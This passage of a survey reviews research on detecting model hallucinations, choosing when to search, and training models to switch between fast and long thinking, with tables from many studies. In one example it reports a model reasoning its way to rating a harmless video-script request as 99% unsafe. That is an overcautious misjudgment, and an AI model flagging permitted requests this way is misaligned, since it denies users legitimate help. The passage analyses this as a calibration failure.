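The system can also prompt the model to output a confidence value with its answer, which adds only a few tokens and works with any model. Sah and colleagues found that these values were far too high. The three models' average confidence was 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66, while their exact-match scores were 36%, 38% and 23%. Exact match is strict, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

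An inflated score can still work if the developer sets the threshold from data, as the example of 0.99 and 0.95 showed. Sah and colleagues set theirs this way and got 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so their system searched unless the model stated complete certainty. With GPT-5.5, it searched on at least 95.8% of the questions in every test, so it was barely selecting which questions to search.

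The confidence values that models state are also coarse. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with token probabilities on a related task, detecting unsafe text, with the threshold set so that the model would flag at most 1% of safe texts. Without thinking first, QwQ-32B caught 30.6% of the unsafe texts using token probability and 10.0% using stated confidence. On five of the nine test sets, it caught none using stated confidence. Chegini and colleagues suggest that the model uses too few distinct values for such a fine threshold.

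Training can improve the signal. Guo and colleagues rewarded a model according to its stated confidence *p*:

- reward for a right answer = 2*p* − *p*²
- reward for a wrong answer = −*p*²

If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states probability *p*, the expected reward is 2*qp* − *p*², which is highest when the model states its true chance of being right (*p* = *q*). Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%.

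A model that always stated a confidence of 0.358 would also be well calibrated, so that result alone doesn't show that the trained model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. The trained model scored 0.166, while a constant 0.358 would score about 0.23, so the trained model's confidence must distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some degree.

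### Reading the model's activations

While processing text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on labeled examples to recognize activation patterns that accompany wrong answers. Running a probe takes very little computation. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), it takes less than half a millisecond once the model has processed the text. A probe can also work before the model answers. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) proposes two probes that use the model's activations on the question, one to detect missing knowledge and one to detect ambiguous or conflicting knowledge.

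Simple probes can do very well under controlled conditions. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.952 with logistic regression, which would be enough to make the losses in the simulation by Yona and colleagues negligible. But they used matched pairs of examples, which real questions don't come in, and they limit their claims to that setting. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) evaluated several detectors of this kind on data from other tests. Their performance dropped substantially, and none of them transferred consistently.

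Tan and colleagues compared probes with three other signals on four models and two tests, SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the eight combinations of model and test.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
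| Probe, trained on the other test | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same test | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails in the last column because it measures disagreement between samples, and self-consistent errors are by definition the ones where samples agree. Every other signal also gets worse on these errors, including those that never compare samples, so the model's internal state distinguishes these errors less clearly from right answers too.

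The last row suggests a remedy, in which a second model reads the first one's answer and another probe reads the second model's activations. This helps because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. The obstacle to using probes is that a developer needs the model's activations, as well as labeled answers to questions that resemble future ones.

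### Asking the model to review its answer

A prompted review, such as the one by PRIME's Reflection Agent, adds at least one model call to every question, even the easy ones. It can locate a flaw in the reasoning, which a single score would not do. But the reviewing model usually has the same knowledge as the model that wrote the answer.

In an early study from 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when asked to correct themselves without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Outside feedback means anything the model didn't produce itself, such as search results or the outcome of running a program.

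In Chain-of-Verification, also from 2023, the model turns the claims in its draft into short questions, answers them separately, and revises the draft where the answers disagree with it. To check a list of politicians born in New York, for example, it would ask where each person was born and answer without seeing the list. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists the method among the ways to reduce hallucination, since the model checks its own facts before it settles on an answer. Answering the questions separately keeps the draft from influencing the check, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, and an error the model makes consistently will probably recur in the separate answer.

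Later studies examine the parts of self-correction separately. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) cites work that distinguishes finding a mistake from fixing a known one, and correcting wrong answers from preserving right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports Li's 2026 finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do. Li attributes this to stronger models making deeper errors. Longer review doesn't reliably help either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, accuracy falls as self-correction gets longer beyond some point, although harder questions might cause both the longer corrections and the lower accuracy.

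A trigger only has to detect that something is wrong, not fix it, because the slow path can then bring in new evidence. Failed self-correction is therefore weaker evidence against PRIME's design than it first appears, since the model may have noticed a problem that it couldn't repair. The direct evidence on detection is still mediocre. In the table above, P(True), a one-word review, reached at most 0.75 on self-consistent errors.

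### Thinking before the verdict

Chegini and colleagues tested whether a model detects hallucinations better if it thinks first. The model received a question, a passage and an answer, and judged whether the passage supported the answer. Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, judged 83.0% of cases correctly with thinking and 71.9% without. But when the threshold was set to allow false alarms on at most 1% of the supported answers, it caught 35.4% of the hallucinations with thinking and 46.5% without.

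Thinking pushes the model's confidence toward the extremes, including when it is wrong. In an example from the unsafe-text task, the model judged a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools. It initially gave the request a 9% probability of being unsafe, but its reasoning moved on to scams and vulnerable people, and by the end the probability was 99%. A threshold strict enough to exclude such confident mistakes also excludes many real hallucinations.

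To see what this means for a trigger, suppose the checker reviews 1,000 answers, 200 of them hallucinated. At the rates for Lynx-8B, it would escalate the following numbers:

| Checker | Hallucinated answers escalated | Sound answers escalated |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking, default threshold | 166 | 138 |
| With thinking, 1% false alarms | 71 | 8 |
| Without thinking, 1% false alarms | 93 | 8 |

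If the slow path is a search that takes little compute, the first row is probably the best choice, because it catches 73 more hallucinations than the last row, though it adds 130 unnecessary searches. If escalation means calling a doctor, or if the slow path often overturns correct answers, the last row is better. A designer should therefore decide what rate of false alarms is tolerable before choosing the checker, since accuracy alone would favor thinking in both cases.

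The pattern does not hold on all six data sets. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with thinking and 26.6% without, again at 1% false alarms. Averaging the two scores worked best overall. Across the six data sets, QwQ-32B caught 39.2% with thinking, 51.8% without, and 58.0% with the average. Averaging also kept the accuracy gain from thinking, but it requires the system to run both checks. These results come from a task in which the checker has a passage to compare with the answer. A fast answer without retrieval has no such passage, so the results apply most directly to a check made after a search.

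### Judging the question alone

*Adaptive-RAG* (2024) chooses a strategy before generating any answer, so it never produces a fast answer and then discards it. A small language model uses the question to choose between answering directly, searching once, and searching in several steps. Its training labels come partly from which of these strategies succeeded on past questions and partly from the kind of test each question came from.

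The classifier can misjudge a question that is simple in form but obscure. "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" takes one hop, but many models don't know the answer. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, measured how well the classifier predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B could answer without searching. Its AUROC was close to chance on three tests of mostly single-hop questions (0.49 to 0.58) and higher on three multi-hop tests (0.62 to 0.71). The form of a question is apparently a better guide to how many steps it needs than to whether the model knows the facts.

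### Choosing how much to search

Adaptive-RAG chooses how to respond based on the complexity of the question. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes PCC, a fact-checking system that chooses based on the kind of doubt. PCC computes two scores for each claim, certainty and consistency. Certainty is normally the difference between the probabilities of the verdicts "True" and "False". For consistency, the model writes several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. Another program estimates how strongly the explanations in each pair contradict each other, and consistency is one minus the average of these estimates.

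Take the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that knows the capital will name Canberra under either assumption, so its explanations agree. A model that doesn't may defend whichever assumption it received. The two scores together select one of four routes:

| Certainty | Consistency | What PCC does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers at once |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations disagree most |
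| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for that |
| Low | Low | Runs a deep search, with repeated rounds of queries, reading and reflection |

Wang and colleagues compared PCC with four other fact-checkers on three sets of claims. They measured F1, which here combines precision and recall in labeling claims, rather than the word overlap described earlier. With GPT-4o, PCC scored highest for both true and false claims on all three sets. It led the next best system by 2 to 4 points on two sets and by 8 points on HoVER, which contains four-hop claims. The HoVER sample had only 190 claims, so the standard error is about 3 points by the rule of thumb used for PRIME. The 8-point lead is therefore probably real, but a 3-point lead on a sample of that size could be chance.

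The closest competitor, FIRE, uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. Wang and colleagues ran PCC with FIRE's search module, so that only the signal differed, and PCC still did better. PCC's benefit depends on the model. On one dataset, it raised the F1 for false claims from 0.23 to 0.66 with GPT-3.5-turbo, but only from 0.65 to 0.68 with GPT-4.1.

The case for combining the two scores is less clear. PCC was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and data set, but in 10 of them one of its two components, usually consistency, was better calibrated than PCC. The evidence for the separate routes is also mixed. For claims with high certainty and low consistency, targeted search beat deep search on all three data sets, by 2 to 12 points. For claims with low certainty and high consistency, the paper's text contradicts its table on which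 search did better on two of the three sets.

Measuring consistency also takes a lot of computation. With three explanations on each side, PCC would need six extra generations and 18 checks for contradiction before deciding whether to search. Wang and colleagues say that PCC avoids unnecessary searches, but they don't report how many claims took each route, so the amount of computation it saves is unknown.

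### Triggers compared on the same questions

Moskvoretskii and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running 35 retrieval triggers on the same model and the same 3,000 questions. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. The table shows averages over their six tests. DRAGIN is a relative of FLARE that ignores function words such as "the" when it looks for uncertain tokens.

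| Trigger | AUROC | Right answers | Searches per question | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | – | 32.8% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always search once | – | 38.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Average token entropy | 0.68 | 39.2% | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 0.66 | 39.4% | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.60 | 40.3% | 1.85 | 3.2 |
| FLARE | 0.57 | 37.0% | 2.59 | 3.6 |
| DRAGIN | 0.52 | 41.1% | 2.51 | 5.0 |

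DRAGIN produced the most correct answers, although its trigger was barely better than chance at deciding when to search. It searched 2.5 times per question, so its advantage probably comes from searching more. Average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each token, was the best of these triggers at identifying questions the model could answer without searching. It gained less than a point over always searching, mainly because the model could answer so few questions on its own that the trigger searched on 84% of them anyway. The similarity method appears to need equally little compute, but its count of 1.8 calls includes only the first answer and a second one after each search, not the repeated answers that the method has to compare.

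Choosing when to search matters more where retrieval can make answers worse. On TriviaQA, always searching lowered the share of correct answers from 63.6% to 61.0%, presumably because irrelevant documents misled the model. Using token entropy to decide when to search led to searches on only 30% of the questions and raised the share of correct answers to 65.0%.

Guo and colleagues report a much larger advantage for a trained trigger. Their model, trained to state its confidence, searched on 48% of questions and reached 41.6% exact match. Always searching gave 28.4%, and DRAGIN reached 32.7% while searching on 77% of questions. But the training also changed how the model answers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the trigger. The comparison lacks a control in which the trained model searches on every question.

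In the most recent comparison, from July 2026, Sah and colleagues used the model's stated confidence to decide when to retrieve. Average F1 (word overlap again) was 0.401 without retrieval, 0.467 with retrieval on every question, and 0.483 when stated confidence triggered it. Retrieval on the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 0.459, so the confidence score seems to have picked out questions where retrieval helped.

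One of their results casts doubt on this. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the trigger sent every GPT-5.5 question to retrieval, so it did not distinguish between questions. It still scored 0.015 higher in F1 than always searching, almost the same as the overall gain of 0.016. Random variation between runs could produce a difference of this size. After correction for multiple comparisons, the trigger differed significantly from always searching in only 3 of 18 combinations of model and test, and one of those 3 favored always searching.

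The trigger also retrieved 20% fewer passages but used 28% more tokens, because the system answered most questions twice, first with a confidence score and again after the search. None of the three comparisons separates wrong answers from abstentions, so they show which triggers raise accuracy but not which reduce hallucination.

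## Models that learn when to think at length

Many current models are hybrids that can answer at once or think at length first, so a developer can use one model for both the fast and slow answers. There are three common ways to choose the mode: the user picks a setting, a router sends each request to one of several models, or developers train a model to choose for itself.

In all three, the choice usually comes before any answer exists. A cascade, such as PRIME, reads the fast answer first and then decides whether to escalate. A router doesn't produce a fast answer to the questions it escalates, so with escalation rate *e* its expected cost per question is

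routing cost + (1 − *e*) × fast cost + *e* × slow cost

In the PRIME example, if the slow path takes five times as much compute as the fast one, a router that sends each question to only one path uses 2.23 units plus the compute for routing, compared with 2.54 for the cascade. The reduction is modest, and it requires the router to choose a path based on the question alone, without the model's answer.

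### ChatGPT's automatic router

OpenAI made routing the default in ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users complained within days. According to The Decoder, some suspected that OpenAI was steering costly requests to cheaper models, and paying customers at first had a much smaller quota of reasoning requests. OpenAI raised the quota, let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and fixed what it called buggy routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routers, told Fortune (2025) that he believed, but couldn't confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models.

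In September, OpenAI began testing a router that chooses a model based on a message's topic rather than its difficulty. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that messages on sensitive or emotional topics might go to a reasoning model, with the choice made separately for each message (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but it had also reduced the number of daily users because people preferred speed to better answers. These usage figures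 don't show whether the router picked the right questions for reasoning, or whether free users got more false answers after it was gone.

Paying ChatGPT users kept automatic switching for longer. According to OpenAI's release note of March 17, 2026, reprinted in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI offered them Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved automatic switching to a configuration menu.

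### Effort settings in late 2026

By late November 2026, users of GPT-6 in ChatGPT mostly set the amount of thinking themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with five levels. Instant, Medium, High and Extra High set how long GPT-6 Sol thinks, and Pro switches to the larger GPT-6 Astra. Free users get a smaller model and can select "Think" for harder questions. Automatic escalation remains in ChatGPT Business, where a setting lets ChatGPT add thinking while Instant is selected.

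Claude models combine an effort level set by the user with a learned choice of how long to think. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max. Most Claude models default to high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Users can't turn thinking off on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but the model still determines how much to think about each request. The effort level only changes how likely long thinking is, and even at low effort Claude thinks about problems that are hard enough.

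Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort governs how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies, as well as how much it thinks. In long agent prompts, Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, according to *Effort*. A developer who lowers the setting to save on reasoning may therefore also lose some lookups that would have caught a false statement.

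### AdaptThink

Those pages explain how to steer Claude's choice, but not how Anthropic trained it. Academic work fully describes how to train a model to make such a choice. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) began *AdaptThink* by measuring where thinking helps. They tested an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on 500 competition math problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions with thinking and 16 without. The researchers prevented thinking by inserting an empty thinking section. Accuracy was about the same in both modes on the three easiest levels, and slightly higher without thinking on the easiest one.

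They then trained the model to skip thinking as often as possible without losing accuracy. Nobody had to label problems as easy or hard. Before training, the original model attempted each problem 16 times, and its share of right answers became the baseline for that problem. During training, each response received a score called an advantage:

advantage = *δ* × *s* + *R* − baseline

Here *s* is 1 if the response skips thinking and 0 if it doesn't, *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *δ* is a small bonus. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Averaged over many responses to one problem, the fast mode wins only if

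accuracy without thinking + *δ* > accuracy with thinking

and if the left side also exceeds the baseline. Zhang and colleagues set *δ* to 0.05, so the model should give up at most five points of accuracy on a problem to avoid thinking about it.

A reasoning model almost never skips thinking on its own, so at first it would produce almost no fast responses to learn from. Zhang and colleagues solved this by forcing the first token of each response. Half the responses to each problem began with the marker that ends the thinking section, and half began with a word that usually starts a long thinking section, such as "Alright". The model then wrote the rest as usual. This even split continued throughout training, so the model always had examples of both modes and couldn't settle permanently into one.

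The size of the bonus controls the trade-off between accuracy and compute. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 5.5 points and responses became 33% shorter with a bonus of zero. With a bonus of 0.1, responses became about 65% shorter, but accuracy fell by half a point. Even with no bonus, the model skipped thinking on 70% of grade-school problems.

The fast mode can drift toward the slow one during such training. Zhang and colleagues searched the 7B model's fast responses for words typical of thinking, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The share containing them rose from 0.9% before training to 4.2% after. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines a similar drift under GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method that samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the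 average. Among responses to the same question, those that GRPO reinforced resembled the thinking mode more than those it penalized. In a test of one training step, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones each pushed the model toward that mode.

### Thinkless

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, taught the same 1.5B model both modes before training it to choose. In the first stage, the model imitated pairs of answers to the same problem, a long one by DeepSeek-R1 and a short one by a small math model. Each answer began with one of two control tokens, which marked it as short or as thinking. In the second stage, the model produced the control token itself, and each response earned a reward:

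- right answer in short mode: 1
- right answer in thinking mode: 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is between 0 and 1
- wrong answer in either mode: −1

If the short mode is right with probability *p* and the thinking mode with probability *q*, their expected rewards are 2*p* − 1 and (2 − *γ*)*q* − 1. Thinking therefore has the higher expected reward when *p* < *q*(1 − *γ*/2). AdaptThink and Thinkless both compare these two accuracies, but AdaptThink subtracts a fixed margin from the thinking mode's accuracy, while Thinkless reduces it by a percentage.

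With ordinary GRPO, the model almost stopped using its thinking mode within 120 updates because GRPO averages each response's update over all its tokens. The control token of a 500-token answer therefore carries about ten times the weight of one that opens a 5,000-token answer, so short answers had the most influence on how the model learned to choose a mode. Fang and colleagues instead gave the control token a weight of 1/1,000 regardless of response length. With a weight of 0.5, the model learned more quickly which mode to choose, but they warn that this can assign problems to the thinking mode before the short answers have had time to improve.

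With the fixed weight, the model thought more often at first, because thinking was more accurate. It returned to short answers as those got better.

### Tokens saved and accuracy kept

Both teams tested the 1.5B model on grade-school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500) and 30 very hard ones (AIME 2024). The table compares the original model, which always thinks, with the trained one.

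| Method and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Questions with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, GSM8K | 79.0% | 83.1% | 978 | 480 | 13% |
| AdaptThink, MATH-500 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 4,887 | 1,782 | 23% |
| AdaptThink, AIME | 29.4% | 31.0% | 12,073 | 6,679 | 60% |
| Thinkless, GSM8K | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 | 624 | 13% |
| Thinkless, MATH-500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 | 2,555 | 52% |
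| Thinkless, AIME | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 | 7,099 | 100% |

Both methods cut the number of tokens by about half or more, and both trained models think more often on harder tests. Part of the reduction comes from shorter thinking rather than from skipping it. On AIME, Thinkless used thinking for every question and still wrote 61% fewer tokens.

Whether training lowered accuracy depends on the baseline. On MATH-500, the two trained models scored almost the same, with AdaptThink at 82.0% and Thinkless at 81.8%. AdaptThink appears to have gained 1.4 points and Thinkless to have lost 4.3 only because the same original model scored 80.6% in the first paper and 86.1% in the second. The baselines probably differ because AdaptThink capped the context at 16,000 tokens, which would cut off some long reasoning before it reached an answer and so favor a method that shortens responses.

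Training on math problems also explains part of AdaptThink's accuracy gain. A competing method, which always has the model think but penalizes length, was trained on the same 40,000 problems and raised average accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for AdaptThink. However, it reduced token use by only 25%, compared with 53% for AdaptThink.

Fang and colleagues also compared Thinkless with a router, a separate model that estimated each problem's difficulty and sent it to either a reasoning model or an ordinary one. On AIME, the router sent only 47% of the problems to the reasoning model and got 16.7% right, ten points below Thinkless. Fang and colleagues argue that an outside router can't determine which problems the target models can solve. But on GSM8K, the router was more accurate than Thinkless (85.9%) and used slightly less compute. It did well there because it sent nearly every problem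 to the ordinary model, which was better at them than the reasoning model.

### Dual-MindVLM and its hallucination test

The main tests of AdaptThink and Thinkless measure accuracy and length. Lin, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models*, also ran a hallucination test on their model, Dual-MindVLM, which answers questions about images. They had noticed that ordinary vision-language models already write long answers to math problems and short ones to questions about what an image shows. Their training turns that habit into two explicit modes:

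1. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers each training question several times, for example eight. If the answers average under 100 tokens, the question gets the label "fast", and if they average over 200, it gets "slow".
2. The researchers remove questions that the model always or never answers correctly. This left 37,506, split almost evenly between the two labels.
3. The model then writes eight responses to each question. Four must open with the phrase for the assigned mode, "Short Thinking:" or "Long Thinking:", and the other four are free.
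4. GRPO rewards each response with 1 point for a right answer, plus 1 point for the assigned phrase or half a point for the other one.

The labels thus record how long the base model's answers usually are, and the researchers never checked whether a longer answer to a given question would be better. But without the labels and the forced openings, the model soon used only the fast mode, and its accuracy on one math test fell by 3.0 points.

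Lin and colleagues also forced the trained model to use a single mode. Averaging their results over six tests gives the following:

| | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.5% | 208 |
| Dual-MindVLM, always fast | 70.2% | 90 |
| Dual-MindVLM, own choice of mode | 71.7% | 170 |
| Dual-MindVLM, always slow | 72.0% | 205 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the training as a whole, since even the fast mode beats the base model with less than half the tokens. Choosing the mode uses 17% fewer tokens than always thinking slowly, but lowers the score by 0.3 points.

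To measure hallucination, they used HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 multiple-choice questions about images from *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025). The last of the five options is always "None of the above". The table shows overall accuracy from the two papers and how often a model chose "None of the above" when that was the correct answer.

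| Model | Accuracy, Lin and colleagues | Accuracy, Tong and colleagues | Correct "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-MindVLM | 71.7% | – | – |
| ThinkLite | 71.3% | – | – |
| VL-Rethinker | 70.3% | – | – |
| R1-VL | 68.7% | 68.7% | 20.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 67.5% | – | – |
| R1-Onevision | 66.9% | 67.1% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | – | 72.2% | 32.3% |

Lin and colleagues write that Dual-MindVLM beats its competitors "by a clear margin" and conclude that two modes reduce hallucination better than uniformly long reasoning. Dual-MindVLM's lead over ThinkLite is 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the standard error for a test of this size is about 0.3 points by the rule of thumb applied to PRIME. Its leads over the other four models are larger, but those models also differ from it in training data and methods.

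More seriously, Lin and colleagues left out the base model. It scored 72.2% in tests by Tong and colleagues, above Dual-MindVLM and all five rivals. The two papers' scores seem comparable, because the scores of the two models that appear in both differ by less than 0.2 points between papers. Dual-MindVLM's score may have fallen less than those of models trained to reason at length throughout, but there is no evidence here that learning two modes reduced hallucination.

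Overall accuracy is also a weak measure of hallucination on this test. "None of the above" is correct for only 14.57% of the questions, so a model that never chose it could still score 85%. R1-Onevision, which other researchers trained from the same base model, correctly chose that answer more often than the base model did, although its overall accuracy was five points lower. But it also chose that answer wrongly more often (7.7% against 3.2%), so it was more cautious but no better at recognizing when caution was justified. Lin and colleagues don't report these rates for Dual-MindVLM.

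### Hard questions and unknown facts

All these switches respond mainly to difficulty, and a question can be easy to reason about but impossible to answer from memory. For example, giving an obscure botanist's date of birth takes no reasoning, only a fact that the model may never have learned. By contrast, counting the whole numbers below 1,000 that contain the digit 7 takes several steps but no facts beyond arithmetic.

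Suppose a model solves the puzzle 40% of the time without thinking and 90% of the time with thinking, and never gives the right date in either mode. The three training methods would treat the questions as follows, with *δ* = 0.05 for AdaptThink and, as an example, *γ* = 0.5 for Thinkless.

| | Puzzle | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, average advantage | fast −0.45, slow 0 | fast +0.05, slow 0 |
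| Thinkless, expected reward | fast −0.20, slow +0.35 | fast −1, slow −1 |
| Dual-MindVLM | "slow" if the usual answer is long | removed from training |

A model trained with AdaptThink would learn to answer the date question fast, because the bonus is the only difference in reward between the modes. This saves compute, since thinking wouldn't have helped, but the user still gets a false date. A model trained with Thinkless would learn nothing from the question, since every response earns the same reward. Neither method favors declining over inventing a date, because "I don't know" scores just as badly.

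Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues also trained their switches on math problems, which models rarely get wrong for lack of facts. AdaptThink's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, comes closest to a test of factual knowledge. The trained models thought before answering 84% of its questions. The larger one scored 63.6%, against 63.4% before training, and used 32% fewer tokens. So the switch carries over to other subjects, but the exam has no option to decline, so it can't show whether the switch responds to gaps in knowledge.

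Companies describe the switch between fast and slow answers in similar terms. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* says that Claude weighs the complexity of a request and may answer a simple factual question without thinking. TechRadar advises readers to use ChatGPT's Instant mode for simple questions, such as the average speed of a jumbo jet. That advice works for well-known facts but not for obscure ones. OpenAI says that since September 2026, ChatGPT Voice can use a stronger model not only to reason through harder questions but also when it needs to search.

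The same reward formulas would work for missing knowledge if the slow mode could look things up. If a search found the botanist's date of birth 80% of the time, the slow mode's expected reward under Thinkless would rise from −1 to +0.2, and the model would learn to switch to it. Reinforcement learning that teaches models to search relies on the same principle. Guo and colleagues used a less direct method, rewarding accurate confidence and then letting low confidence trigger a search. HaluSearch, which is designed to reduce hallucination, also switches between fast and slow thinking, but its slow mode doesn't look anything up.

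## Thinking longer without looking anything up

Thinking often helps even with questions that only require recalling a fact, such as the botanist's date of birth. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave open models trivia questions and real Google queries, both with normal thinking and with an empty thinking section. Without thinking, the share of right answers was 6.9 percentage points lower on average. The score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA fell from 60.1% to 45.2%.

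The explanation that best fits the evidence is that models store many facts they can't recall immediately, and thinking helps them recall some of these.

### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to separate the facts a model lacks from those it has but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Thirteen models from 2025 answered several questions about each fact, eight times per question. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

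A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks that recreate the original Wikipedia context. In one, the model receives the article up to the words "Bobby Paterson" and must continue it. In the other, it receives the same passage with a question about the bassist in place of the unfinished sentence. Thinking is off in both tasks to keep the model from working out an answer it hasn't stored.

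A fact counts as known if the model correctly answers all four ordinary questions about it without the passage. In two of them the model must name the band's bassist, and in the other two it must name the bassist's band. The models answered these questions once with thinking and once without.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 25–33%. The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for five of the 13 models.

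| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled | Neither encoded nor known | Not encoded, but known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

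In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but didn't know directly. GPT-5 recovered 21.5 of 33.7 points, or 64%. Among facts that the model hadn't encoded, thinking led to the right answer for only 5–20%. If thinking mainly helped models deduce answers, the difference between the two groups would probably be smaller, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

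With thinking on, the models trained to think became more consistent and more often got most or all of their eight answers right. This counts against another explanation Calderon and colleagues considered, that thinking only makes answers more varied, so that one of eight is more likely to be right. The Gemma 3 models, however, which think only because the prompt tells them to work step by step, became less consistent. A developer who adds such a prompt to a small model may therefore not get the benefit that GPT-5 gets from thinking.

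Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from the most-visited fifth (99.5%). But without thinking it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the obscure pages, against 84.6% from the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the obscure pages and 11.3 for the popular ones. Reverse questions were also harder than forward ones, except in multiple-choice form, where models recognized answers that they couldn't produce unaided. (People with a word on the tip of the tongue are in a similar position.)

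Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how the two are defined. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts, but all four questions for only about 65%. So about half of its recall failures count as failures only because knowing a fact requires recall in both directions. A user who just wants the name of the bassist would see far fewer recall failures.

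The 95–98% figure is also not an estimate for facts in general, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately picked facts that models were likely to have encoded. They took them from a source that nearly every developer trains on and dropped any that led to ambiguous questions. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other kinds of text. Results for a company's internal records, or for a botanist known from one old journal, would presumably be very different.

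Within the sample, better recall probably means fewer hallucinations. The models rarely declined to answer or gave answers too vague to grade, so most failures were wrong answers, and recalling the fact turns a wrong answer into a right one. This wouldn't follow on a test where models often decline, because longer thinking can also change how often a model tries to answer.

### Starting on the wrong word

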